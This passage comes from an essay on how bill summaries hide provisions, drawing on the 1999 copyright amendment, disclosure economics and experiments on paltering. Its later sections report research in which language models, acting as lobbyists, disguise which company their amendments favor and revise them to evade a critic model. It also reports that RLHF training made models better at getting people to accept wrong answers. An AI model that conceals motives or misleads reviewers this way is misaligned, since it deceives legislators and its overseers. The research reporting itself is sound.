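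Those involved gave their accounts at a hearing in May 2000, which the House Judiciary Committee published as *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire* (2000). Representative Zoe Lofgren said that members outside the final negotiations "believed and trusted" that the change was only technical. Representative Howard Berman knew about the amendment but had also thought it was only technical. A union official called him on November 18 to object and faxed him a lawyers' letter half an hour before the House passed the bill.

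The amendment's defenders denied that anyone had sneaked it in. Howard Coble, who chaired the subcommittee, said that two staffers had raised it several days before the negotiations ended, that all the negotiators' staff had a chance to review it, and that nobody objected. He believed it merely put existing practice into law, because the Copyright Office had registered recordings as works made for hire since 1972. Hilary Rosen, who led the record companies' trade association, said it was intended to clarify the law, not change it.

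Paul Goldstein, a law professor at Stanford, made the legal argument. He said that a song on an album is a contribution to a "collective work", and that collective works were already on the list. He also warned that if recordings were not works made for hire, backup singers, musicians and engineers could claim a share of the rights and tie up a recording in disputes. Marci Hamilton of Cardozo School of Law replied that the list was exclusive, so any addition had to be a real change. She thought the industry's contracts proved nothing, because copyright lawyers put "work made for hire" into contracts whether or not the law allows it. Two federal district courts had recently found that recordings did not fit any of the nine categories, but neither had considered Goldstein's argument in any depth.

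Berman came to think he had been wrong to see the change as technical. He said each side had a reasonable reading of the old law, and writing one reading into the statute ruled out the other. His point applies equally to the word "clarifying". A provision that settles a real legal dispute makes the law clearer, but it also takes away a valuable argument that one side could have made in court.

In October 2000, U.S. Congress' *Work Made For Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000* (2000) repealed the change, retroactive to the day it became law. It removed the four words and required courts to give no legal significance to either their addition or their deletion, which left the original dispute unsettled. The artists had succeeded within a year, but they were famous, had lawyers, and could not have used the right before 2013 anyway. People without these advantages might not have found the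 clause until it harmed them.

### Why intent is hard to prove from the text

Everyone at the hearing could read the four words and the heading above them, but they disagreed about how the words got there. Representative John Conyers doubted that the change was an accident, because people in the industry had wanted it for years. Berman said nobody had asked him for it before in 18 years, and that there had been no conspiracy. Marybeth Peters, the head of the Copyright Office, called the amendment a substantive change that took important rights from performers, but also a "reasonable and good faith attempt" to solve a real problem. In the commentary *C’right Change Spells Trouble For Artists*, Chaitovitz described it as a change made at the record companies' request "under the guise of a mere 'technical' correction".

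The text is consistent with all of these accounts. Peters herself at first thought the amendment reflected industry practice, so an honest expert could have mistakenly written the same words as a careless or dishonest staffer.

The water-plant summary could also be innocent. An official may have written the note on clause 7 from an early draft in which the clause only defined terms, and nobody updated the note. A colleague may have written the note on clause 11 assuming that "emergency period" meant floods and droughts. The result would match the dishonest summary word for word. Every summary leaves out most of the text, so an omission alone is weak evidence of dishonesty.

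Secrecy isn't good evidence of bad intent either. Berman recalled that celebrities had asked him to stop strangers from registering their names as web addresses, and that he had helped get a fix into a bill on the House floor. The celebrities were delighted, but Berman said he would have been amazed if five members had known what was happening.

The Utah court did not have to settle what the legislative leaders intended, because its test was what a reasonable voter would believe. The circumstances look suspicious but ambiguous. The leaders took over writing ballot titles when the lawsuit was already under way, but months before the July ruling, so they can't have been responding to that ruling.

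Someone who does need to prove intent will usually have to look beyond the final text, and earlier drafts may help most. If an official first wrote that clause 11 "suspends appeals during emergency periods", and a superior changed this to "makes related changes to appeals", it would be hard to blame the vague wording on haste.

A pattern across many summaries can also help distinguish deliberate omissions from careless ones. Suppose that half of the material provisions in an agency's bills favor the agency and half restrain it. If its summaries omit six of these provisions and all six favor the agency, carelessness would produce that result only about one time in 64, or (½)⁶. This calculation assumes that the omissions are independent. Often they are not, because one late amendment can add several provisions that a hurried official then leaves out together.

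## Why readers do not treat silence as a warning

A legislator who suspects that a summary hides something could assume the worst about anything it leaves out, without having to prove what the drafter intended. If every legislator did this, drafters would gain nothing from leaving things out. In the early 1980s, economists argued that sensible buyers should treat sellers' omissions the same way.

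### Why hiding should fail

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can print it on the label, but can't lie. If the label is blank, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same logic, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six.

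To apply this reasoning to the water agency's bill, suppose legislators know that the bill must deal with appeals somehow. The appeal rights are equally likely to be at any level from 1 (almost none) to 5 (very strong), and the stronger they are, the more legislators like the bill. The agency knows the level and can point to the clause that proves it. It is allowed to stay silent but not to lie.

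If agencies always stayed silent, legislators would guess the average level, 3. An agency with a bill at level 4 or 5 would do better by saying so. Once those agencies speak up, silence can only mean level 1, 2 or 3, so the legislators' guess falls to 2. An agency with a bill at level 3 then has a reason to speak too.

| Levels that might stay silent | What legislators guess from silence | Levels that gain by speaking |
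|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Only an agency at level 1 stays silent, and its silence gives it away. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result using game theory. In his model, a salesman can report or conceal each fact he knows about a product. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters. Milgrom points out that this requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something, in effect by verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know."

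### Why the argument fails for summaries

Several of the argument's premises hold fairly well for bills. One is that readers know the drafter has the information. An agency normally knows what is in its own bill, although an official working from an old draft may not. Two others are that the drafter cannot lie and that readers can check the drafter's statements. Anyone can compare the summary with the published text, so an outright lie is at least risky.

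But disclosure must also take almost no effort, which isn't true of a summary. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. Explaining this contribution properly might mean giving the patient four years of medical training, so the patient can infer little from the doctor's silence about it. Explaining a clause takes much less time, but a bill may have hundreds of them, and a summary that explained them all would be about as long as the bill, so even an honest drafter has to leave most of them out.

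Suppose a bill has 200 provisions and a legislator knows that exactly one is harmful. Before the legislator reads the summary, each provision has a 1 in 200 chance of being the harmful one. The summary describes 40 provisions, all harmless. Each of the other 160 now has a 1 in 160 chance, so the probability has risen from 0.5% to about 0.6%. A legislator who treated every omission as a warning would have to check all 160, which is most of the bill.

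Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only *k* of the salesman's facts. The salesman can then do best by reporting the *k* most favorable. The buyer knows this and assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one reported. This inference is sensible but weak. A legislator who reads about a bill's 40 most attractive provisions can infer that the other 160 are no more attractive, but not whether they are routine or disastrous.

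In practice, legislators don't know whether a bill contains a harmful provision at all. Suppose they think that one bill in ten does, and that drafters never mention such provisions. Summaries of bills with and without a harmful provision then look the same, because a drafter without one has nothing to mention. After reading either summary, legislators should still think the chance is one in ten. The five-level example worked differently because every bill had some level of appeal rights, so an agency with strong ones had something good to report.

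An honest drafter could write in a bill's summary that "no clause limits anyone's right to appeal". If honest drafters did this routinely, legislators would have reason to worry when the sentence was missing. But a bill could do harm in countless ways, and no summary could rule them all out, so these statements help only with harms that someone has thought to ask about.

Asking does seem to help. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) describes a negotiation experiment by Schweitzer and Croson in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never volunteered the fault. They were far more likely to admit it when buyers asked directly, though some lied instead. But while a computer buyer knows to ask about the hard drive, a legislator reading about water-treatment plants may not think to ask whether the agency can declare an emergency without a reason.

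Psychologists call the tendency to overlook missing information *omission neglect*. The buyer of the apples notices a blank label because they know it should have a number on it, but a reader who has never opened a bill has no such expectation about clause 11. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* makes a related point about senders who can choose which of several attributes to disclose. Readers have to work out why they are seeing these attributes and not others, and if they don't, selective disclosure can benefit the sender.

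### Whether people are suspicious enough

Even when silence reveals bad news, people may not draw the right conclusion from it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game that removed most of the complications of real summaries. A sender knew a secret number and could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver tried to guess it. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver for a more accurate one.

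Senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so they overestimated the withheld numbers. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and the senders who withheld more were those who expected receivers to make this mistake.

Receivers did learn when they got immediate feedback after each round, and play moved toward full disclosure. Legislators rarely get such feedback. Nobody routinely tells them after a vote what the summary left out, and a harmful clause may not affect anyone for years. Mike Flood learned about the contempt section only from a constituent's question.

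Jin, Luca and Martin ran a second experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure* (2018), in which the sender had to disclose the secret number but could make it hard to read. The 294 participants played 30 rounds each, randomly switching between the two roles. The number was between 1 and 10, and the sender chose whether the receiver saw it as a single number or as a string of up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess, and both players learned the answer after each round.

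Senders with a 9 or 10 mostly showed a single number, while those with a 1 or 2 mostly chose the full 20. When a report contained at least 15 numbers, the true answer averaged 3.71 and receivers guessed 4.22 on average. This error of half a point on a ten-point scale was small, but it made complexity profitable for senders with low or middling numbers, even in the second half of the experiment. Feedback did not eliminate this error, although it had largely corrected receivers' misreading of silence.

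The receivers understood what the senders were doing. When the researchers asked them afterwards what number usually lay behind a report of 16 to 20 numbers, they said 2.5 on average. The true average was 3.6, so they were too suspicious. But when they saw such reports during the game, they had guessed 4.2, which was too high.

Jin and colleagues think the receivers trusted their own arithmetic too much. Suppose a receiver adds up 20 numbers in a hurry and gets 7. Senders with a 7 usually chose a much shorter report, so the receiver should suspect a mistake and guess lower. A receiver who is sure of the sum will answer 7. In a separate test of similar sums, 34% of participants got all four questions right, but 42% thought they had. Their estimates of how well others had done were almost exactly right on average.

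The journal version of *Complex Disclosure* is more cautious, saying that either overconfidence or naivety about the senders' strategy could explain the mistakes. If overconfidence is the cause, warning legislators that departments bury bad news might do little good. They may already believe it but still feel reassured by a particular memorandum because they trust themselves to have spotted anything important.

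Vagueness can work in a similar way. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) found that senders profited from vague messages by fooling receivers who thought less carefully about strategy. Requiring precise messages made them easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything. A ban on labels such as "makes related changes" might likewise lead some drafters to leave the clause out of the summary, at least where the rules allow it.

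All of these games used small stakes and numbers that had one right answer. A legislator can ask colleagues for advice and has more than 60 seconds. But the players knew that the sender wanted to mislead them and exactly what information was at issue, while readers of an official summary often know neither.

### How people judge omissions and misleading truths

A drafter also has to consider what will happen if someone discovers the provision. People tend to forgive omissions more readily than harmful actions. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave people stories in which someone caused the same harm, with the same intention, either by acting or by failing to act. In one, a tennis player named John wants his opponent, Ivan, to fall ill before their match. Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the house salad dressing at the restaurant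 where they are eating. John can recommend the dressing or keep quiet while Ivan orders it.

Participants often rated harmful omissions as less immoral than harmful acts, and those who did also tended to think that omissions don't cause outcomes. An agency that leaves a clause out of its summary can likewise argue that the omission didn't cause the harm, because the clause was in the bill and legislators chose not to read it.

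Most techniques for hiding a provision, however, involve more than silence. Rogers and colleagues use *paltering* to mean making true statements to create a false impression. Their example is President Bill Clinton's reply in January 1998 to a question about Monica Lewinsky: "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the statement true. If the water agency wrote that clause 11 "makes related changes to appeals" because it hoped legislators would stop reading there, it was paltering.

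Paltering can mislead even a careful reader who is looking for gaps, because it leaves none. The drafter can feel honest while doing it. Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, with more than 1,750 participants according to Time. They found that many negotiators would rather palter than lie. Those who paltered tended to get better deals than those who told the truth, but they had a higher risk of getting no deal and of damaging their reputations.

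The people who paltered thought about whether their statements were true, while the people they misled thought about having been misled. Once the deception came out, the victims judged paltering about as harshly as lying, which the palterers had not anticipated. The victims were especially critical when the misleading statement answered a direct question, which gives legislators another reason to ask direct questions.

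One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other studies, which Gino denies. Three of the four co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data for Gino's papers, that Gino helped collect data for one pilot study but for none of the six experiments. The fourth did not know. This makes the experiments more trustworthy than readers might assume from Gino's name alone. But the experiments are still mostly about negotiators, who can walk away from a deal more easily than a legislator can reject a budget.

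### When hiding a provision pays

A simple model shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose a drafter wants a provision that would fail if reviewers knew about it. The drafter gains *G* if the provision passes unseen and loses *L* if someone catches it. The check rate, *q*, is the chance that anyone compares the summary with the text. The catch rate, *d*, is the chance that a comparison finds the provision. The chance of getting caught is therefore *q* × *d*, and the drafter's expected payoff from hiding the provision is:

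(1 − *qd*) × *G* − *qd* × *L*

If the drafter gets nothing by being honest, hiding is the better choice whenever *qd* is less than *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 10 and *L* is 40. The loss from getting caught is then four times the gain from success, but the threshold is only 10/50, or 0.2. If people check 10% of summaries and a check finds 60% of hidden provisions, the chance of getting caught is 0.06. That is well below the threshold, and hiding a provision has an expected payoff of 7.

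Improving the catch rate alone would not deter this drafter, because even if every check found every hidden provision, the chance of getting caught would rise only to 0.1. Checking more often would work, but if checks still found only 60% of hidden provisions, the check rate would have to rise above one in three. Increasing *L* would also work, but it would have to rise to about 157, nearly four times its current value, which is one argument for legal liability.

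In some cases *L* may be close to zero. Whether or not anyone deliberately hid the 1999 copyright amendment, its repeal only put the record companies back roughly where they had started. If the worst that can happen is repeal, a drafter with no reputation to lose has little reason not to try hiding a provision.

The chance that someone finds a hidden clause depends heavily on how many people might check the full text. Only 6% of participants in the 2012 ballot experiment clicked through to it, but one reader is enough to find a clause. If 20 legislators' offices each had an independent 6% chance of checking a bill, there would be about a 71% chance that at least one did. Real offices are less independent, because members often assume that a committee has read the bill. A drafter would be least likely to be caught hiding a clause in a dull bill that few people care about.

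The model also assumes that finding a provision is enough to stop it, but the House passed the contempt section despite the letter objecting to it. And the model assumes that an honest drafter gets nothing, though reviewers may accept a provision they dislike as part of a larger bill, as Don Bacon did. If the provision has a chance *p* of passing when disclosed, hiding it is better for the drafter only when *qd* is below (1 − *p*) × *G* / (*G* + *L*). With an 80% chance of passing openly, the threshold in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.04, and the drafter does better to disclose.

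The model also leaves out honest mistakes. A drafter who omits a provision by accident may face the same loss as one who hides it, since the two summaries can be identical. Raising *L* would then frighten honest drafters too. They might protect themselves by mentioning everything, which would make a harmful clause easier to hide in the summary.

Reputation and repeated dealing may matter most. A government department writes summaries for the same legislature year after year, so one scandal could lead legislators to check its next twenty bills. For the department, *L* includes everything it would have gained from their trust. A campaign committee that exists for one ballot measure has no future dealings to protect. Grossman assumed a seller who would never deal with the buyer again, because that seller has the strongest incentive to mislead.

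## What language models leave out or disguise when they draft and summarize

A drafter who hides a provision normally knows it is there, but legislative staff who have a language model write a bill or summary may not, because the model can write a harmful definition or drop an important condition without being asked. A model can also disguise a provision at a user's request. Researchers have studied both problems, though mostly on material other than summaries of laws.

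### AI drafting in Congress

In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida drew criticism over the summary of an amendment her office had filed to the annual defense bill. The summary opened with a garbled line containing a time stamp and the words "Claude responded" because a staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Luna said that most staff use AI and that using it for a summary was not illegal.

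The House Committee on Rules publishes short summaries of amendments, which, according to one of its 2025 lists, are based on information from sponsors. A chatbot's description of an amendment could therefore end up in an official list. The mistake in Luna's summary was easy to see, but a missing provision would not have been.

House guidance lets staff use AI to help write a bill but not to finalize it. Most staffers who spoke to the reporters didn't know the rules, and nobody the reporters asked could name anyone the House or Senate had formally disciplined for breaking them.

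The House Office of the Legislative Counsel receives many AI-written drafts. One person who has advised the office told Politico that its lawyers take longer to fix these drafts than they would to write the bills from scratch, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Four staffers involved in drafting said that using AI is becoming routine.

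Two very different figures for the growth in the office's workload have circulated with this story. The last row of the table is the second row minus the first.

| Period | Requests, previous Congress | Requests, current Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |
| The 13 months without the first 60 days | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |

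Neither figure measures AI use. The office counts every request, whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and it counts an AI draft once even if the draft takes three times as long to fix. After the first 60 days, the office received fewer requests than in the same part of the previous Congress. That would be odd if AI had caused the early surge, because more staff were taking up AI at the time.

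The 72% comes from *Statement of Warren Burke* (Burke, 2025), by the head of the office. He presents it as part of a long rise in legislation and does not attribute it to AI. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the Congress that began in 2015 and 10,564 in the one that began in 2023, and most of that increase came before ChatGPT existed. In his 2026 testimony, Burke did say the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

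Burke also says that, to save time, the office now has a "formatting only" track, which puts a client's existing text into the right format without legal review. This may matter more than the volume, because a staffer could send an AI-written bill down this track, and it might reach the House without a lawyer having read it.

People who work with the office told Politico about small errors that could change what a bill does. A model may write a tax deduction where the sponsor wanted a credit, or cite the wrong statute. In one example, a bill defines "state" as the 50 states, which can shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal program. A summary saying that the clause "defines 'state'" would be true but would hide the exclusion, even if nobody intended it.

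Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had been put to a vote in either chamber. That doesn't rule out bills with some AI-written clauses, and one staffer said that people who use AI tend not to talk about it.

### Undisclosed AI text in two parliaments

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for the equivalent of such clauses in written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish parliament. They trained a program to distinguish texts from before 2021 from AI-written versions of the same texts, then ran it on newer parliamentary texts.

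When the program judged each document as a whole, it classed 2.1% of British statements from early 2026 and 6.5% of Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session as AI-written. It wrongly flagged only one British statement from 2021 and one Swedish motion from the 2021–22 session. When the researchers counted any document with at least one suspicious paragraph, the recent figures rose to 15.5% for Britain and 9.4% for Sweden. They searched all the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and found none that disclosed using AI.

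The paragraph figures are less reliable. The British rate rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November 2022. Some of the increase since then could also reflect changes in how ministers and their staff write. But the whole-document figures are hard to explain this way, especially in Sweden, where the rate had been 0.03%. They show that some politicians use AI without saying so, but they don't show that it has made their texts less accurate.

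### An official trial of AI summaries

The acting Librarian of Congress, Newlen (2026), in *Statement of Robert R. Newlen*, called bill summaries the Library's top priority among its AI experiments. The Congressional Research Service tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and fewer than 3% of the results were good enough. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that the service had judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, FedScoop reported.

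We can't infer much from the 3% figure about how often models leave out an important provision. It combines four standards, none of which is completeness, and a summary could fail because of a clumsy or slightly partisan sentence. Some of the models were probably also old. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reports that the research service was already developing five models for this purpose in March 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. The service plans to test five current products, including ChatGPT and Claude, in the 2027 fiscal year.

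For now, the service is looking for smaller jobs that AI can do, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor so that analysts can summarize those first. Donfried described this approach in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. Members' offices don't need her approval to use AI. Representative Keith Self's staff have built an AI tool that summarizes introduced bills and recommends floor strategies, according to the committee's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*.

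### What models lose by accident

In the largest of these tests of accidental loss, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten leading models summarize abstracts and articles from scientific journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, collecting 4,900 summaries over a year. Six of the models systematically overstated the original findings, and up to 73% of summaries had inaccurate conclusions, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*.

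Many of the changes were subtle. "The treatment was effective in this study" became "The treatment is effective". The model dropped the words that limit the claim, though it invented nothing. Conditions and exceptions limit a law in the same way. If a bill entitles tenants to a refund only when they complain within ten days, and a summary leaves out that condition, a legislator could vote for the bill believing that it protects tenants far better than it does.

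The models were nearly five times as likely as people summarizing the same texts to produce broad generalizations. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made them nearly twice as likely to overgeneralize. So a legislative aide who adds "be accurate" to a request may not get a safer summary.

Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models did worse than older ones. Their newer models included ChatGPT-4o, which is now well out of date, so we can't infer from this result how current models would do. But it does show that a more capable model isn't necessarily a more careful summarizer. The test also measured exaggeration rather than omission, and a model might preserve conditions well but still skip whole clauses, or the reverse.

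A drafter can exploit a model's accidental omissions by asking for several summaries and publishing the most convenient one. Without that selection, an accidental omission is as likely to hurt the drafter as to help. If a model leaves out an awkward clause in 20% of its summaries, the chance that at least one of ten omits it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An investigator who read the drafter's instructions would find no request to hide anything.

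### What models disguise on instruction

In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2025) instructed one model to play a lobbyist and suggest amendments that would make a bill secretly favor one company. Another model, the critic, tried to identify the company.

The researchers matched each of 936 real congressional bills with 4 to 12 public companies whose business was related to it, which gave 4,439 bill-company pairs. In each trial, the lobbyist received a summary of the bill and a description of its client, and wrote three amendments. The critic then compared the possible companies two at a time, choosing the one that would benefit more, and a formula turned these choices into a ranking. The critic had identified the true client if that company ranked first.

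The critic then explained what had looked suspicious, and the lobbyist diagnosed its failure, made a plan and rewrote the amendments. The lobbyist could retry this way twice. An earlier version of the paper, *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (2024), gives the detailed results. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training.

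| Lobbyist | Identified by the same model: first draft | After two revisions | Identified by Qwen 72B: first draft | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 23% | 51% | 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 45% | 31% | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen 14B | 61% | 36% | 75% | 48% |
| Yi 34B | 56% | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Mixtral 47B | 45% | 21% | 55% | 27% |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 41% | – | – |

A critic that guessed at random would name the right company about 21% of the time (936 divided by 4,439). By the end, Mixtral did no better than that against its own amendments. Qwen 72B still did about twice as well as chance, but its success rate had halved.

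Having three tries may explain some of this drop, because the lobbyist needed to fool the critic only once. But it can't explain the whole drop for Qwen 72B. If the tries were independent, three ordinary attempts would leave 0.84³, or 59%, of clients identified every time, and more if some clients were easier to identify than others. The actual figure was 41%, so the rewriting must have helped. For the smaller models, the extra tries alone might account for the drop.

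A stronger critic usually caught more, except in Yi's first drafts. When Qwen 72B replaced Qwen 7B as the critic of the smaller model's amendments, the identification rate for first drafts rose from 45% to 86%. Revision still lowered the rate in every case, and the researchers saw the same general pattern when GPT-4 Turbo judged Qwen 72B's amendments.

A lobbyist could also escape notice by writing an amendment that wouldn't help its client. To check for this, the researchers had Qwen 72B judge whether each amendment would directly cause the benefit the lobbyist had planned. For Qwen 72B's own amendments, the score fell from 96% to 84% over the revisions, much less than identification did. Among the amendments that escaped identification in the last round, the score was 76%. Disguising the amendments therefore reduced the benefit to the client somewhat, but usually preserved most of it.

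Ten people checked a sample of 100 of these cases, and their judgments were close to the automated ones. They judged that 90% of the benefits followed from the first drafts and 81% from the revised drafts, compared with automated scores of 91% and 85%. They also rated 83% of the planned benefits as substantial for the company. Where two people judged the same case, they agreed about 75% of the time. But they weren't trying to identify the client, so their answers don't show whether the amendments would have fooled a person.

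Some of the planned benefits were far-fetched. For a bill about the Yurok Reservation in California, the lobbyist proposed sustainable infrastructure to benefit its client, a real estate investment trust, on the theory that the infrastructure might improve communication networks and help the trust trade mortgage-backed securities. In another case, a food retailer with many local suppliers stood to gain from an amendment encouraging schools to buy local produce, which many legislators would support even if they knew about the retailer.

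The test shows that a model can follow an instruction to disguise a motive, and get better at it with feedback. All the models are about three years old, and models in both the lobbyist and critic roles have become far more capable since. The test also concerns amendments rather than summaries. The critic could read every amendment and only had to work out who would gain, whereas a legislator relying on the drafter's summary may not know that a harmful provision exists.

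### When one model writes the text and the summary

The critic in the lobbying test had a short list of suspects and a warning that somebody was hiding a client, which most reviewers lack. In a smaller trial, Qwen 14B's identification rate fell from 62% to 50% when the companies' descriptions were removed, leaving only their names. A legislator who asks a model to "summarize this bill" doesn't provide a warning or a list of suspects.

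If the same model wrote the amendment earlier in the conversation, its summary may also hide whom the amendment favors. An instruction to favor a company without showing it would still be in the conversation, so the drafter wouldn't have to repeat it. The model could describe the amendment in the same broad language it had used to write it, and the two documents would look consistent.

Innocent instructions can also lead to a misleading summary. Suppose a staffer asks a model for a grant program "open to every state and territory", and the model writes a definition that covers only the 50 states. If the model then summarizes the bill from the whole conversation, it may repeat the staffer's words and say that territories can apply. This is similar to a British official writing the explanatory note before seeing the clause. Having the model summarize the bill in a new conversation that contains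 only the bill's text would remove the staffer's words, but not the model's own tendencies.

The more a summarizer's mistakes overlap with the drafter's, the more harmful provisions its summaries will omit. Suppose a model writes a harmful definition in 10 of every 100 bills without recognizing the harm. If a different model summarizes the bills and misses such a problem one time in ten, about one of those ten bills will reach legislators with a summary that doesn't mention the problem. If the summarizer makes exactly the same mistakes as the drafter, all ten will.

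The lobbying test gives slight evidence that a closely related model can sometimes be a better reviewer. Qwen 72B identified the client behind 75% to 86% of the first drafts by Qwen models, but only 49% to 55% of those by other companies' models. Qwen models may write more obvious amendments, or Qwen 72B may find it easier to follow the reasoning of models with similar training. But Qwen 72B was told to look for a hidden beneficiary, so the result is weak evidence of what a model would notice if it were only told to summarize.

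A model can also hide a benefit without an instruction to do so. When the researchers removed the instruction to conceal the client, Qwen 14B still failed to identify the client in about 22% of cases, compared with 38% under the usual instructions. Most amendments that help a company don't mention it by name, so some of these failures would occur even with an honest drafter.

### How training can reward a reassuring summary

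Developers often train models by having people compare or score their answers, then making highly rated kinds of answers more likely. This works well when the raters can tell which answer is better, but a rater who hasn't read a bill can't mark down its summary for omitting a clause. Such a rater may prefer a short, confident summary of the water-plant bill to one that adds an awkward sentence about emergency periods and suspended appeals. After many such ratings, a model could learn to leave these sentences out without anyone wanting it to deceive legislators.

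In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training did not make the answers correct more often, but it made people more likely to accept wrong ones, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. The models were small by today's standards, and their developers have since changed their methods. Unlike summaries, the questions had right answers, so people rating summaries may be even easier to mislead.

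Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that ratings may also explain some of the exaggeration they found, because people may prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. This is plausible, but they also suggest that models may have learned to overgeneralize from scientists, who often do it themselves. A developer could reduce the effect of ratings by having raters read the source before they score a summary, though this would be slow and expensive for a bill of several hundred pages.

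Testing whether a model deceives by omission would take a different experiment from the lobbying test. Researchers could give a model a bill with one clause that legislators would probably reject, tell it that its client needs the bill to pass, and count how often its summaries leave the clause out. Since any short summary omits a lot, they would also need to count how often the same model leaves the clause out when it has no client. If the clause were missing from 70% of the summaries written for a client and 60% of the others, most of the omissions would have happened anyway. If it were missing from only 10% of the others, lack of space would be unlikely to explain most of the omissions in the client's summaries.

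## Software that compares a summary with its source

A reviewer with a new bill doesn't know which clause to look for, unlike a researcher who has planted a harmful one. Software can help by checking that the bill supports each statement in the summary, or that the summary mentions each material provision of the bill. A summary that misleads only by omission will pass the first check, so the reviewer also needs the second, which is much harder to do well.

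### Starting from the summary

A *support check* has three steps. The software splits the summary into separate claims, finds the passage in the source text that bears on each claim, and tests whether the passage implies the claim. The score is a fraction:

support = supported claims / all claims in the summary

*Faithful by Design* (2026) describes a working version of such software, used on 1,800 AI-written summaries of clinical trials. For each sentence in a summary, a small language model estimated the probability that the trial's record implied it. The summary's score was the share of its sentences with a probability above 0.5.

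Some claims in a summary are ambiguous, so whether the source supports them depends on how they are read. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, give the example of a news summary that mentions "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports this if Brexit is a separate item in the list, but not if Trump commented on both. They recommend identifying ambiguous summaries before scoring the rest. A reviewer who finds an ambiguous sentence in a drafter's summary would do better to read the clause than to give the drafter the benefit of the doubt.

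### Starting from the source text

A *coverage check* begins with a list of the provisions in the source text. Someone, or some software, gives each provision a weight for its importance and then looks for it in the summary:

coverage = weight of the provisions that the summary covers / total weight of all provisions

In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) built a check of this kind for summaries of court opinions and scientific articles. One language model breaks each important argument into small factual statements, and another marks each statement as covered, missing or wrong. The software averages the results within each argument and then across arguments, so every argument counts equally. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) acknowledge that some facts matter more than others, but say that getting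 experts to weight them is costly in fields such as law.

The weights matter a great deal for the water-plant bill, in which clauses 7 and 11 together let the agency prevent appeals against its own decisions. Suppose each of the twelve clauses contains one fact and the agency's summary has one true statement about each clause. The support score is then 12/12, or 100%. But the summary covers the facts in only ten clauses. It leaves out those in clauses 7 and 11, which it describes only as "defines terms" and "makes related changes to appeals".

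| Weight of each hidden fact | Weight of each other fact | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10/12, or 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 10/20, or 50% |

If the pass mark were 80%, the same summary would pass with the first set of weights and fail with the second. It would fail if each hidden fact weighed more than 1.25, so whoever chooses the weights decides whether the summary passes. An agency that checked its own summary could give every clause the same weight and defend this as neutral.

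The agency could also raise its score by making the bill longer. If it added 88 more routine clauses and summarized them all honestly, coverage would rise to 98% with equal weights, or 91% if each hidden fact still had a weight of five. A reviewer would learn more from a list of the missing provisions than from the percentage.

The list of provisions can also be flawed. If the entry for clause 7 is "defines 'emergency period'", a checker could reasonably decide that the summary covers that clause. A list with one entry per clause will also omit the combined effect of clauses 7 and 11 unless someone adds an entry for it.

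### Why models miss gaps

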